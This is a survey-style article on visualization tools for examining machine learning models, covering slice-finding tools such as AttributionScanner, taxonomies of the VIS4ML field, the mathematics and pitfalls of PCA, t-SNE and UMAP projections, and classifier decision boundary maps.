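# Visualization tools for understanding, diagnosing and refining machine learning models (VIS4ML)

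## What the tools are for and how they are built

Researchers in visualization for machine learning (VIS4ML) build interactive visual tools for people who develop, examine or use machine learning models. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers choose a general form, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. No one writes down the resulting rules, and a large model has far too many weights for anyone to read. VIS4ML tools therefore display a model's inputs, intermediate computations and outputs so that people can work out why it behaves as it does, find its faults and change it.

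*AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) shows what such a tool can reveal about a classifier, a model that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. Xuan and colleagues trained one to recognise gray hair using CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of faces, and it classified 98.03% of test images correctly. But a program that always answered "not gray" would be right about 96% of the time, because the collection has about 23 faces without gray hair for every face with it, according to *Imbalanced Deep Learning by Minority Class Incremental Rectification* (2018). The classifier's accuracy was also only 72.41% on one group of photographs, for which it relied on the background and made little use of the hair.

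Researchers call such a group a slice, meaning a subset of the data that shares a property and on which analysts measure performance separately. Low accuracy is only one warning sign. In other slices the classifier relied on mouths or eyes, and some slices with this kind of fault had good accuracy, so analysts would have missed them even with a complete list of scores.

A tool draws on the computations inside the hair classifier, which is a neural network. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) describes such a network as a stack of layers, each made of many small units. A unit typically takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple function to it and passes on the result, called the unit's activation for that input. A layer's activations form a long list of numbers that describes the photograph at that depth, and the last layer turns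 this description into a score for each class. The hair classifier is a convolutional network, the usual type for images at the time. Its layers slide small pattern detectors across the picture, so most activations still correspond to a place in it.

Visual analytics, the tradition most of these tools come from, combines computation with interactive graphics so that a person can steer what the computer calculates and shows next. In the hair study, machine learning experts first marked two slices in which the classifier clearly used gray hair. The program then estimated how likely it was that the classifier relied on something irrelevant in each of the other slices, and the experts examined the slices with the highest estimates. The program makes these estimates by spreading the experts' marks to nearby points, which assumes that sound and unsound slices lie far apart. Xuan and colleagues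 concede that this assumption may fail for a classifier with many classes.

### Three aims

The tools are usually described as having three aims, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models*. Understanding means learning why models behave as they do and why they differ from each other. Diagnosis means finding out why training fails to converge or falls short of acceptable performance. Refinement means guiding experts to improve a model's performance and robustness. In one of the paper's examples of refinement, a user picked 43 training images from a tool's tree-shaped display of the data and obtained a classifier with 97.43% accuracy.

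The hair study involved all three. The experts began with understanding, by checking that the classifier used hair where it performed well. They then diagnosed two faults. In the slice with 72.41% accuracy, the classifier relied on backgrounds. In another slice, the "errors" were photographs mislabelled as gray-haired. That fault is in the data, so it calls for new labels and is little evidence against the model. This use of "diagnosis" is somewhat broader than the 2017 definition, because the training had gone well by the usual standard. Most later work uses the broader sense.

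For refinement, Xuan and colleagues took the slices with misplaced reliance, covered the misleading regions of those photographs with random noise and trained the classifier again. Accuracy rose from 98.03% to 98.08%, or about eleven more correct answers in a test set of some 20,000 images. On that measure almost nothing happened. The change shows up in a second measure, which compares accuracy when noise covers everything except the hair (C) with accuracy when noise covers the hair itself (S). With m as the mean of the two, the score is

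(C − S) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m)),

and a value near 1 means that the classifier depends on the hair. For the original classifier C was 97.2% and S was 97.6%, so hiding the hair did no more harm than hiding the rest. The published score is 0.068, although these two accuracies give about −0.08 by the formula; either figure is close to zero. After retraining, C was 98.2% and S fell to 96.0%, for a score of 0.369. An accuracy of 96% is about what the constant answer "not gray" would earn, which suggests that the new classifier had little left to go on once the hair was gone.

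The same procedure produced a larger gain in plain accuracy on Waterbirds, from 85.7% to 90.4%. The makers of this image dataset pasted birds onto backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water. The experts in the study knew about this deliberate bias, so Waterbirds is an easier test of discovery than a model with unknown faults.

### The parts of a tool

Most VIS4ML tools are built in a similar way, and AttributionScanner is a fairly typical example. It starts with the photographs, their true labels, the classifier's answers and the activations of a late layer of the model. It then adds a heatmap for each photograph, computed with Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each region of the picture contributed to the answer.

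Because 200,000 heatmaps are too many to look through, the program summarizes them. For each photograph, it averages the activations over all positions, giving more weight to those the heatmap marks as important. This produces one list of numbers per photograph, reflecting both its content and what the classifier used. A projection method places these lists as points on a plane, and a clustering algorithm divides the points into groups called slices, 50 in the hair study. Since the clustering uses positions on the plane, any distortion from the projection also affects the slices. Finally, the program generates a synthetic image for each slice, adjusting it until its activations resemble the slice's average, to show what the photographs in the slice have in common.

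The user sees all this in coordinated views, which are linked charts where selecting items in one highlights the same items in the others. AttributionScanner has a table of slices with their scores, a mosaic of the synthetic portraits and a panel with the individual photographs and heatmaps. Its designers first tried the table and the panel alone and found that numbers did not lead users to the faults in high-scoring slices. A scatterplot of the photographs did not summarise the slices, so they added the mosaic. But for the slice with 72.41% accuracy, the mosaic showed colourful patterns with no recognisable content, and only the heatmaps revealed that the classifier was using backgrounds.

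Liu and colleagues report the concern that several linked charts can complicate diagnosis. They describe a tool called Squares, whose designers therefore put the scores, errors and confusions between classes into a single display.

Selecting items is the most common form of interaction. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 184 systems in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* and found selection in 90.2% of them, requests for details in 66.3% and filtering in 58.7%. Simple operations like these can determine what a user finds. The experts discovered the reliance on backgrounds by sorting the hair slices by accuracy, and the wrong labels by sorting them by estimated misplaced reliance.

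Other tools fill in the same parts differently. *SliceTeller* (Zhang, Ono and colleagues, 2022) was used on the same hair-colour task but defines slices by written attributes of the photographs. This makes every slice easy to name, but someone must first supply the attributes. The tool also estimates, before any retraining, how much improving the model on one slice would worsen it on others. In *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for checking vision models, the user can type a description. One expert who suspected that snow confused a car detector searched for "car in the snow weather" and moved a slider until the group held 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. The detector's precision in this group (the share of its detections that were real cars) was 0.38, and its recall (the share of real cars that it found) was 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. Because the group is so small and the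 user set its boundary with the errors in view, these figures are a reason to collect more snowy pictures but hardly measure how snow affects the detector.

Model developers are the traditional audience for these tools, and the tools built for them expose training settings and inner layers. Hohman and colleagues also identify model users, who have some technical background but did not design the network, and non-experts, who mostly encounter the tools in teaching. Domain experts may know a great deal about the subject but little about models. Liu and colleagues describe a public relations manager who examined a display of news topics and found two false matches between Xbox games and sports games. When she removed one, the system corrected both. In the survey by Xing and colleagues, outside evaluators, who check models that others have built, are a third, much rarer audience.

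### Ways of ordering the field

Besides grouping tools by the three aims, researchers commonly group them by the stage of model building they serve. In *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2020) sorted 259 papers from ten years of visualization journals and conferences into techniques used before, during and after model building.

| Stage | Main tasks | Papers |
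|---|---|---|
| Before | Improving the data and their labels (31); choosing input variables, the measured properties that a model receives (6) | 37 |
| During | Understanding (30), diagnosis (19) and steering (29) of the model | 78 |
| After | Reading a model's results on fixed data (43) or on data that change over time (101) | 144 |

More than half of the papers belong to the last stage, where the model is finished and the tool helps people explore its output. Yuan and colleagues note that such tools usually don't show the model's inner workings. The number of papers on tools that do show them is therefore considerably smaller than the total.

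Tools are hard to classify by stage when an analysis moves back and forth between stages. The hair study would count as work during model building, but its mislabelled photographs are a data preparation problem. *VIS4ML* (Sacha, Kraus and colleagues, 2018) instead describes the process itself, using an ontology, a formal catalogue of the things in a domain and the relations between them. The ontology has four steps: preparing the data, preparing the learning, learning the model and evaluating it. Each step includes both human and machine processes, and arrows lead from later steps back to earlier ones. A tool can then be shown as a path through the diagram. The hair study's path would start at evaluation, return to the data when the experts' marks are used to produce the noise-covered photographs, and then go through learning and evaluation again.

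Sacha and colleagues traced 21 published systems in this way and counted their goals, allowing several per system. Sixteen systems helped users examine the model's structure, 16 helped them judge its results, and only 8 dealt with the input data. Ten systems offered views of the learning process, but these mostly let users watch the training and seldom let them intervene. Sacha and colleagues also tried the diagram on a doctoral student's handwriting-recognition network, which made too many errors. They drew the student's workflow as a path and used it to find points where a visualization might help. The student then began to record snapshots of the network's behaviour on misread characters, which led to a different scaling of the images and changes in the network's design. The account gives no error rates from before or after, so it shows how someone might use the diagram but not how much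 it helped.

Hohman and colleagues used a looser scheme for work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), classifying each tool by why, who, what, how, when and where. Under this scheme, the hair tool helps developers (who) debug a model (why) after training (when) by showing activations and heatmaps (what) in a mosaic of grouped images (how), for photographs of faces (where). The scheme helps readers find a tool for a given job, but it does not trace how a finding leads to a change in the model, which the ontology does well.

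All of these schemes need to separate VIS4ML from a neighbouring field, ML4VIS, in which researchers use machine learning to solve visualization problems or to help people analyse data, for instance by having a model suggest a suitable chart. In VIS4ML, researchers use visualization to examine the model itself. The two are easy to confuse because VIS4ML tools also use machine learning. AttributionScanner, for example, uses clustering to draw its mosaic. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) started with 555 candidate papers from 2016 to 2022 and kept only 180 after removing the ML4VIS work. Claims about the size or growth of the field therefore depend heavily on where an author draws this line.

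### From network diagrams to language models

Early displays showed the network itself. In 2005 Tzeng and Ma presented a diagram of a small network that classified points in a head scan as brain or non-brain. Dots represented units, and thicker lines marked more important connections. According to Liu and colleagues, the diagram showed that the network had ruled out brain tissue at one point mainly because of the point's position, but needed nearly all of its inputs to classify another point correctly. Such diagrams work for a few dozen units, but with more units the lines cover one another.

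Interest grew after 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus published a method for projecting what a convolutional network had learned back into pixels, which let researchers see the patterns a layer responded to. By then, networks were too large to show in a simple diagram. CNNVis, a 2017 system, handled thousands of units and millions of connections by grouping similar units, drawing one representative for each group and bundling the lines between them. Much of the work from 2016 to 2018 concerned convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks, which process text or other sequences one step at a time. LSTMVis let users search for recurring patterns in a recurrent network's internal state, and engineers at Facebook used ActiVis to compare activations across groups of examples they defined. Few of these systems became widely known. Hohman and colleagues describe TensorBoard, which Google included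 with its TensorFlow software, as arguably the best known, and much of its screen shows line charts of accuracy and error during training.

From 2019, the range of models studied widened to include networks that generate images and networks that work on graphs. Xing and colleagues found that language models have dominated since 2022. With these models, users have begun to type instructions to the model under study as well as click on charts. Language models can have billions of weights, so drawing their individual units and connections, the starting point in 2005, is not feasible.

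## Placing data and hidden layers on a plane

A scatterplot of examples avoids the clutter of a network diagram because it needs only one dot per example, however large the network is. To make one, a tool records the activations of a single layer for each example. A layer of 1,000 units gives each example 1,000 numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point in 1,000-dimensional space. Examples with similar activations lie close together. The tool then projects the points onto a plane and colours them by class. The user can see whether the layer separates the classes, which examples lie among the wrong class and whether one class falls into several groups.

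Engineers often call such a list of numbers an embedding, especially when a model produces it to represent a word, a song or a picture.

### Why some distortion is unavoidable

In three-dimensional space, four points can all be at distance 1 from each other, at the corners of a triangular pyramid, but on a plane only three can. A fourth point placed at the centre of their triangle is only 0.58 from each of the others. If it is placed outside the triangle, at distance 1 from two corners, it is 1.73 from the third.

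The problem gets worse with more dimensions. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) point out in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* that 11 points can all be equally far apart in ten dimensions. They also describe the "crowding problem". Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only 4. A point can therefore have many more moderately distant neighbors than the plane has room for. A method that draws the small distances accurately has to place most of these neighbors much too far away.

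How much harm this does depends on the data. Points that lie near a curved sheet inside the larger space can flatten out quite well. But according to *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026), no projection can in general preserve both distances and neighbourhoods when the data vary in many more than two independent ways.

### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest of the common methods. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and uses each point's positions along these two directions as its screen coordinates. Like a shadow on a wall, the plot can shorten the distances between points but never lengthen them, so dots that are far apart stand for points that really differ. Dots that touch may also stand for very different points, if the difference runs in a direction that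 the plot leaves out. PCA gives the same picture on every run. *Embedding Comparator* (2019), a tool for comparing the embeddings of different models, uses PCA by default for this reason and because it leaves the overall arrangement undistorted.

t-SNE gives up on most distances and concentrates on neighbours. It first turns the distances in the original space into probabilities. With Dᵢⱼ as the distance between points i and j, the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

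pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−Dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−Dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all points k other than i. The number σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of point i reaches. The user controls it indirectly by choosing a perplexity, typically between 5 and 50. For each point, the program searches for the σᵢ at which

2^H(Pᵢ) = perplexity, with H(Pᵢ) = −Σⱼ pⱼ|ᵢ log₂ pⱼ|ᵢ.

Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count for a point. A point with 30 equally likely neighbours has a perplexity of exactly 30. The program then combines the two probabilities for each pair into one value, pᵢⱼ = (pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ) / 2n, where n is the number of points. This gives even an outlier, which no other point would pick as a neighbour, some influence on the layout.

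On the plane, t-SNE uses a different formula. With dᵢⱼ as the distance between two dots,

qᵢⱼ = (1 + dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + dₖₗ²)⁻¹,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different dots. The term (1 + d²)⁻¹ falls much more slowly with distance than the exponential does. At d = 3 it is 0.1, while exp(−d²) is about 0.0001. Moderately distant points can therefore sit far out on the plane without much penalty, which is how van der Maaten and Hinton relieve the crowding.

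Finally, the program looks for the layout that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the q values reproduce the p values:

C = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

Because pᵢⱼ multiplies each term, the sum grows much more when neighbouring data points are placed far apart than when distant ones are placed close together. The program starts with the dots in random positions and moves them in small steps. Each step pulls a dot towards those for which p is larger than q and pushes it away from those for which p is smaller. Different starting positions can produce different pictures.

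For the four equidistant points, every pᵢⱼ is 1/12, or 0.083. With one dot at the centre of the triangle, q is 0.100 for pairs that include the centre and 0.067 for pairs of corners, and the cost C is 0.020. C is zero only when all four dots are on the same spot, which makes the q values equal too. A low cost therefore means that the neighbour probabilities match, which is possible even when every distance is wrong.

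McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced UMAP, the main alternative, in *UMAP* (2018). It links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight w between 0 and 1. It then arranges the dots so that similar weights v, computed from distances on the plane, agree with the originals. Its cost is the cross-entropy,

Σ [w log(w / v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − v))].

The first part pulls neighbours together, much as in t-SNE. The second part penalises layouts that put unlinked points close together. In practice the program estimates this repulsion from a random sample of pairs instead of summing over all of them, which helps with large datasets. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) calls this negative sampling. UMAP is still a neighbour method, and most of the cautions about t-SNE plots also apply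 to it.

### Hidden layers before and after training

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, used t-SNE to see how training changes a hidden layer. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,000 units each on two collections of digit images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They projected the activations for 2,000 test images from each collection before and after training. They measured how well the classes separated using the neighbourhood hit, which is the share of each dot's k nearest dots that belong to its class, averaged over the plot, with k set to 6.

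| What the plot shows | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% | 20.94% |
| First hidden layer, trained | not given | 52.78% |
| Last hidden layer, trained | 98.36% | 67% |

Rauber and colleagues had expected an untrained MNIST network, with its random weights, to separate the digits poorly, yet the digits already formed clear groups. Most of this separation came from the raw pixels, which gave a neighbourhood hit of 89.12% when projected directly, and the random weights preserved much of the similarity between images. Clear groups in a plot of a trained layer are therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything. Comparing the plot with those of the untrained layer and the raw pixels gives better evidence. For MNIST, training raised the neighbourhood hit to about 9 points above that of the pixels.

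For the house numbers, training accounts for far more of the separation, and the later layer separates the digits better than the first. A convolutional network trained on the same photographs had a higher neighbourhood hit, at 85.02%, and a higher test accuracy, at 93.76% compared with 77.38%. Its plot showed each digit split into two groups, depending on whether the digit was darker or lighter than its background.

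Separation on the plane does not always follow accuracy so closely. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, a convolutional network classified 78.7% of the plotted images correctly, but the neighbourhood hit was only 53.43%. The network's output layer can use all 512 activations of the last hidden layer, whereas the plot has only two coordinates. Rauber and colleagues therefore conclude that clear separation implies an easy task for the classifier, but not that overlap implies a hard one.

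They also wanted to show how the activations changed during training. Separate t-SNE runs were unsuitable because a small change in the data can move whole clusters to new places. So they pooled the activations from six stages of training into one projection and joined each image's six dots with a line. A project page from Utrecht University describes the result for MNIST, in which the lines fan out from a mixed centre into separate classes. The bundle of lines for the digit 4 is less distinct, and the page recommends further training with images of that digit but reports no test of this advice. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a projection method designed for this purpose, which includes the links between successive training stages in its calculation.

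The same approach works for units. Rauber and colleagues drew one dot per unit and placed units close together when their activations rose and fell together, or in exact opposition. The units most useful for recognising an 8 were scattered over the plot before training and lay side by side afterwards. For these plots they used multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to reproduce all the distances between units, because the overall arrangement mattered more than close neighbourhoods.

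### Interactive plots

Rauber and colleagues did much of their work by selecting dots and looking at the images they represented. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool of the same name, built at Google, that lets people explore data this way in a web browser. In informal interviews, engineers and researchers told the team that they wanted to inspect a point's nearest neighbours, see the overall arrangement and its clusters, and find meaningful directions in the data.

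The plot is in the middle of the screen, in two or three dimensions. When the user clicks on a dot, the plot highlights its nearest neighbours and a panel lists them with their distances. The program finds these neighbours in the original space, so the user can check the projection against them. If the highlighted dots are scattered across the screen, the projection has separated points that are close together in the original space. The user can also isolate a group of dots and project it alone, so that the other points don't affect the layout.

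The tool computes the ten strongest PCA directions and lets the user choose two or three of them to show the overall arrangement. It offers t-SNE for neighbourhoods and clusters. The user can also define a meaningful direction by typing two searches. The tool averages the points that match each search and draws an axis from one average to the other. Unlike the axes of a t-SNE plot, this axis has a meaning that the user chose. In a collection of phrases from emails, this method revealed a regular relationship between phrases ending in a full stop and those ending in an exclamation mark.

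Newer tools handle far more data. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Apple that draws up to 4 million points at 60 frames a second on a laptop chip. It uses UMAP and links the plot to charts of other properties, so a user looking at 196,630 wine reviews can filter by country or price and see which dots remain. It also finds and names clusters automatically, but like AttributionScanner it looks for them on the plane, so it also labels groups that UMAP has created or split by mistake. Ren and colleagues measured drawing speed and compared the tool's features with those of five others, but left a user study for later.

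### What a plot supports

In a t-SNE or UMAP plot, dots that lie close together usually stand for similar examples, and a compact group usually stands for a real cluster, but individual neighbours can be wrong. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that UMAP misrepresented the closeness of two true nearest neighbours among units learned from a language model. Clusters can also be artefacts, since a low perplexity can break even structureless data into clumps. Repeating the projection with other settings and starting positions is worthwhile before relying on a group.

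Distances between clusters mean much less, as the t-SNE formula shows. If σᵢ is 1 and another cluster lies 10 units away, the numerator of pⱼ|ᵢ is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². At 20 units, the numerator is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Both are practically zero, so almost nothing in the cost function makes the program draw the more distant cluster farther away.

The size of a cluster is misleading for a similar reason. If one cluster is twice as spread out as another but otherwise identical, the perplexity search makes σᵢ twice as large for its points. The neighbour probabilities are then the same, so the two clusters take up about the same area on the screen. Users therefore have no basis for concluding that a tighter-looking group is more uniform.

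Empty space is equally hard to interpret. The formula used on the plane falls slowly with distance, which widens the gaps, and a blank area does not mean that no inputs belong there. An inverse projection can generate a synthetic example for a blank position, but there is no real example to check it against.

### Measuring the errors

Analysts can put numbers on some of these faults. Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021), in *UnProjection*, list trustworthiness and continuity among the established measures. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close on the plane but not in the original data:

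T(k) = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k).

Here the inner sum covers every j that is among the k nearest dots to i on the plane but not among its k nearest points in the original data. The term rᵢⱼ is the rank of j among the original neighbours of i. With k = 6, a false neighbour that ranks seventh in the original data adds 1 to the sum, and one that ranks thousandth adds 994. Continuity uses the same formula with the two spaces exchanged, so it penalises missing neighbours, which the projection has moved away. Both measures equal 1 when every point keeps the same k nearest neighbours.

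A plot can score close to 1 on both measures and still have meaningless gaps between its clusters, because neither measure covers long distances. Rauber and colleagues advise users to check a projection with quality measures first. They argue that the patterns in a good projection are really present in the data, but this holds only for the kinds of patterns the chosen measure covers. To check distances, an analyst needs a measure like stress, which compares the distances on the plane with the originals.

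The neighbourhood hit has a different weakness, because it uses class labels and ignores the original distances. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2024) note in *Classes are Not Clusters* that a class may consist of several clusters and that several classes may share one cluster. When classes overlap in the original data, an accurate projection therefore scores lower than one that exaggerates their separation. In the hidden-layer study, this means the neighbourhood hit mixes the effects of training and t-SNE. Computing it among neighbours in the original 1,000 dimensions would separate the two effects.

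### Misuse and proposed remedies

Warnings about these plots have circulated for years, apparently with little effect. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that use projections. t-SNE appears in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. The team sorted the papers by what analysts wanted to learn from the plots, then used earlier benchmarks and user studies to judge which methods suit each purpose. t-SNE and UMAP suit finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, while PCA and MDS are better for judging distances between points or clusters, cluster density and how far apart classes lie. Papers that looked for neighbours, outliers or clusters mostly used suitable methods, but papers with the other purposes often used t-SNE or UMAP anyway. About 44% of papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

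The hidden-layer plots are partly sound by this standard. Jeon and colleagues accept that t-SNE can show how much classes mix, which the neighbourhood hit measures, but not how far apart they are.

The reviewers judged each paper by the method it used and left out settings such as perplexity, because hardly any paper reported them. Some papers also did not state their purpose, so the reviewers inferred it from the case studies. The exact rates of misuse are therefore uncertain. PCA and MDS were also misused in around half of the papers that used them, which suggests that the problem is not limited to t-SNE and UMAP. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA and similar methods much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, but sometimes interpret the plots in ways that risk spurious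 conclusions.

Interviews with 12 practitioners help explain the pattern. Eight had adjusted settings by hand until the plot was easy to interpret or looked good, and four did so without understanding what the settings do. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads clusters from the plot, because the analyst has selected it for its clusters. Three used UMAP partly because they expected reviewers to object to anything else. Two had asked ChatGPT for a recommendation. Five of eight projection specialists, interviewed separately, blamed the pattern on the well-maintained software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes other methods seem inconvenient.

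Even critics of UMAP have to take care with the software. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, warned that the plots easily mislead people who do not know how the method works. Two months later he updated the post after rerunning the code, this time making sure the program treated its input as distances.

Jeon and colleagues recommend that analysts first decide what they want to learn, then choose a method and a quality measure to match. They then recommend adjusting the settings to improve that measure rather than the look of the plot, and finally marking the points that the projection places badly. Methods such as densMAP, a version of UMAP that also preserves density, may help when one plot has to serve several purposes. PCA can miss curved or otherwise irregular structure, so it is not a universal substitute, and the computing time for MDS grows with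 the square of the number of points.

Other researchers have worked on the checks and on making advice easier to find. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) proposes validating projections by precision and recall. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 papers on making projections more reliable, and the same team published a guide to that literature. More written advice may not change much, however. The pattern of misuse was similar when the 2026 review included only papers published after two popular guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared. Its authors therefore favour software that warns users about unsuitable settings while they work but lets them choose the method. They have not yet built and tested such software.

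## Maps of a classifier's decision boundaries

A scatterplot shows only collected examples. Users have to guess how the classifier would label an input that falls between the dots. They also have to guess where the decision boundary is, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another.

One remedy is to test the classifier close to each known example. Duch (2018), in *Coloring black boxes*, did this with networks that recognise three kinds of wine from 13 measurements. Two of the networks each made one error on the training data. Duch added slight random noise to the measurements and plotted the networks' outputs for the altered copies. One network was more likely to confuse the first and second kinds of wine, and the other was more likely to confuse the second and third. However, this method tests the classifier only near the data.

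A decision map colours every pixel of a plane. Each pixel stands for a synthetic example, and its colour shows the class the classifier assigns to that example. Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea (2018), in *Image-based Visualization of Classifier Decision Boundaries*, compared such a map with a t-SNE plot of 2,000 handwritten digits. In the plot, the groups for 0 and 2 looked equally compact and well separated from the rest. On the map, the zone for 0 contained one small island of another class, while the zone for 2 was much more broken up.

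### Computing a map

The method needs a trained classifier f, a set of examples and a projection P, such as t-SNE or UMAP.

1. P places the examples on the plane.
2. The program learns an inverse projection, P⁻¹, which turns a position on the plane back into a full example. It adjusts P⁻¹ until ‖P⁻¹(P(x)) − x‖ is small for the known examples x.
3. The program lays a grid of pixels over the plane and computes the synthetic example P⁻¹(y) for each pixel y.
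4. It runs the classifier on each synthetic example and colours the pixel by the answer, f(P⁻¹(y)).

t-SNE has no inverse of its own, because it only finds positions for the examples it receives. Espadoto and colleagues therefore train a neural network, NNInv, that can imitate the inverse of any projection. It takes the two coordinates of a position, passes them through four hidden layers and outputs one number per input variable, which means 784 pixel values for an MNIST digit. Their best network for MNIST had an average error of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the user moves the mouse from a 0 to a 6, the generated image gradually changes from one digit into the other.

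A map of 500 by 500 pixels requires 250,000 inverse projections and 250,000 calls to the classifier. The original method can sample several random positions within each pixel, and five samples per pixel raise each count to as many as 1.25 million. The pixel then takes the colour of the majority class, with a paler shade for lower agreement. If the classifier assigns four of five synthetic examples to one class, the agreement is 0.8. Pale pixels therefore tend to lie along decision boundaries.

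Newer methods have since made these maps faster to compute. *Computing Fast and Accurate Decision Boundary Maps* (Grosu, Wang and Telea, 2024) reports a speed-up of more than ten times with very similar maps. *Computing fast and accurate maps for explaining classification models* (Wang, Grosu and Telea, 2025) reports a similar speed-up for maps of numerical quantities as well as classes.

### Distances and islands

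Users often want to know how close an input is to a boundary, since the classifier is more likely to be wrong there. Distance on the screen is an unreliable measure of this, as in any t-SNE or UMAP plot. *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues, 2019) estimates the distance in the original space instead. The program starts from each pixel's synthetic example and finds the nearest real example that the classifier puts in another class. It then tests the midpoint of the line between them, keeps the half in which the predicted class changes, and repeats. Five steps narrow the crossing point to 1/32 of the line.

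The result is an upper limit on the true distance, because the boundary may be closer in a direction that leads to no real example. For neural networks, a program can instead search for the smallest change to the input that changes the classifier's prediction. This estimate is closer to the true distance, but the search takes longer and sometimes fails. Rodrigues and colleagues chose the first method and made pixels brighter the closer they were to a boundary. For images of digits and clothing, most of the classifier's errors lay in these bright areas, which suggests where additional training examples might help.

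Small islands are harder to interpret. An island may be a real pocket of another class that the classifier has learned correctly, a mistake by the classifier, or an artefact of the projection, if P has placed an example among others that it does not resemble. To reduce these artefacts, Rodrigues and colleagues compute the overlap |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| between each example's neighbours on the plane (A) and its neighbours in the original data (B), then leave out the 15% to 20% of examples with the lowest values. The large zones keep their shape and many islands disappear. But the filter is based only on neighbours, so it can also remove an unusual example that the classifier does treat differently.

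The inverse projection can create islands too. In the 2018 digit map, a large island of class 3 surrounded a single 3 that lay near a group of 8s, far from the other 3s. Rodrigues and colleagues concluded that one outlier can strongly affect the classifier in a sparse region. But their map used iLAMP, an inverse projection that blends nearby examples. When Wang and colleagues later examined a position near an isolated 2 in the same kind of data, iLAMP generated a 2 there, while NNInv generated a 6. The size of an island around an outlier may therefore depend more on the inverse projection than on the classifier.

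The choice of the projection P matters at least as much. Rodrigues and colleagues drew 112 maps in 2019, combining 28 projections with four classifiers. The classifiers had to tell T-shirts from ankle boots, a task so easy that a good map should show two compact zones with a smooth border, but several projections did not produce such a map. t-SNE and UMAP were among the five best, and on a harder task with ten kinds of clothing they gave the most compact zones. Maps of different classifiers looked much alike when they used the same projection. Much of what a user sees on a single map therefore comes from the projection, and comparing two maps made with the same projection reveals more about the classifiers.

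### Supervised maps, DeepView and differentiable maps

The original maps are often ragged. *SDBM* (Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues, 2022) tried to make them smoother by training P and P⁻¹ together in one network, which also receives the class labels. For data with 500 input variables, it drew a 300 × 300 pixel map in about 7 seconds, while the original method took about 5 minutes. The zones were also much more compact. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the paper paired the original one with iLAMP, which is slower and less accurate than NNInv.

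Smoother maps are not necessarily more faithful. Oliveira and colleagues argue that theirs fit what is known about the classifiers. Logistic regression, for example, can only produce flat boundaries, so a map full of tiny islands must be wrong. For more complex classifiers they had no known boundaries to compare with, and they did not test how people read the maps. Rodrigues and colleagues had already objected that a projection guided by labels no longer shows the data as they are. In *Stability Analysis of Supervised Decision Boundary Maps* (2023), Oliveira's team found that the maps remain stable when the training set changes, though a stable map can still be misleading.

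SDBM also darkens pixels where the classifier has low confidence. On a collection of news reports, one corner of the map contained no training examples. Three classifiers had low confidence there, but a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible gap, had high confidence. This is useful to know before relying on its confidence scores. On motion data from smartphones, one classifier had an isolated, low-confidence zone that the other three lacked, and Oliveira and colleagues inferred that the zone was probably wrong. This finding is weaker than the first because the other three classifiers could share a mistake, so the zone needs to be checked against real examples.

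*DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) lets the classifier influence the projection. It uses a version of UMAP in which two examples count as farther apart if the classifier's predictions change between them. A setting λ between 0 and 1 balances this measure against ordinary distance. Schulz and colleagues propose the maps for examining outliers, inputs designed to fool the classifier and training data that an attacker has tampered with. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (2024) extends the approach to encoder language models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for tasks such as classification.

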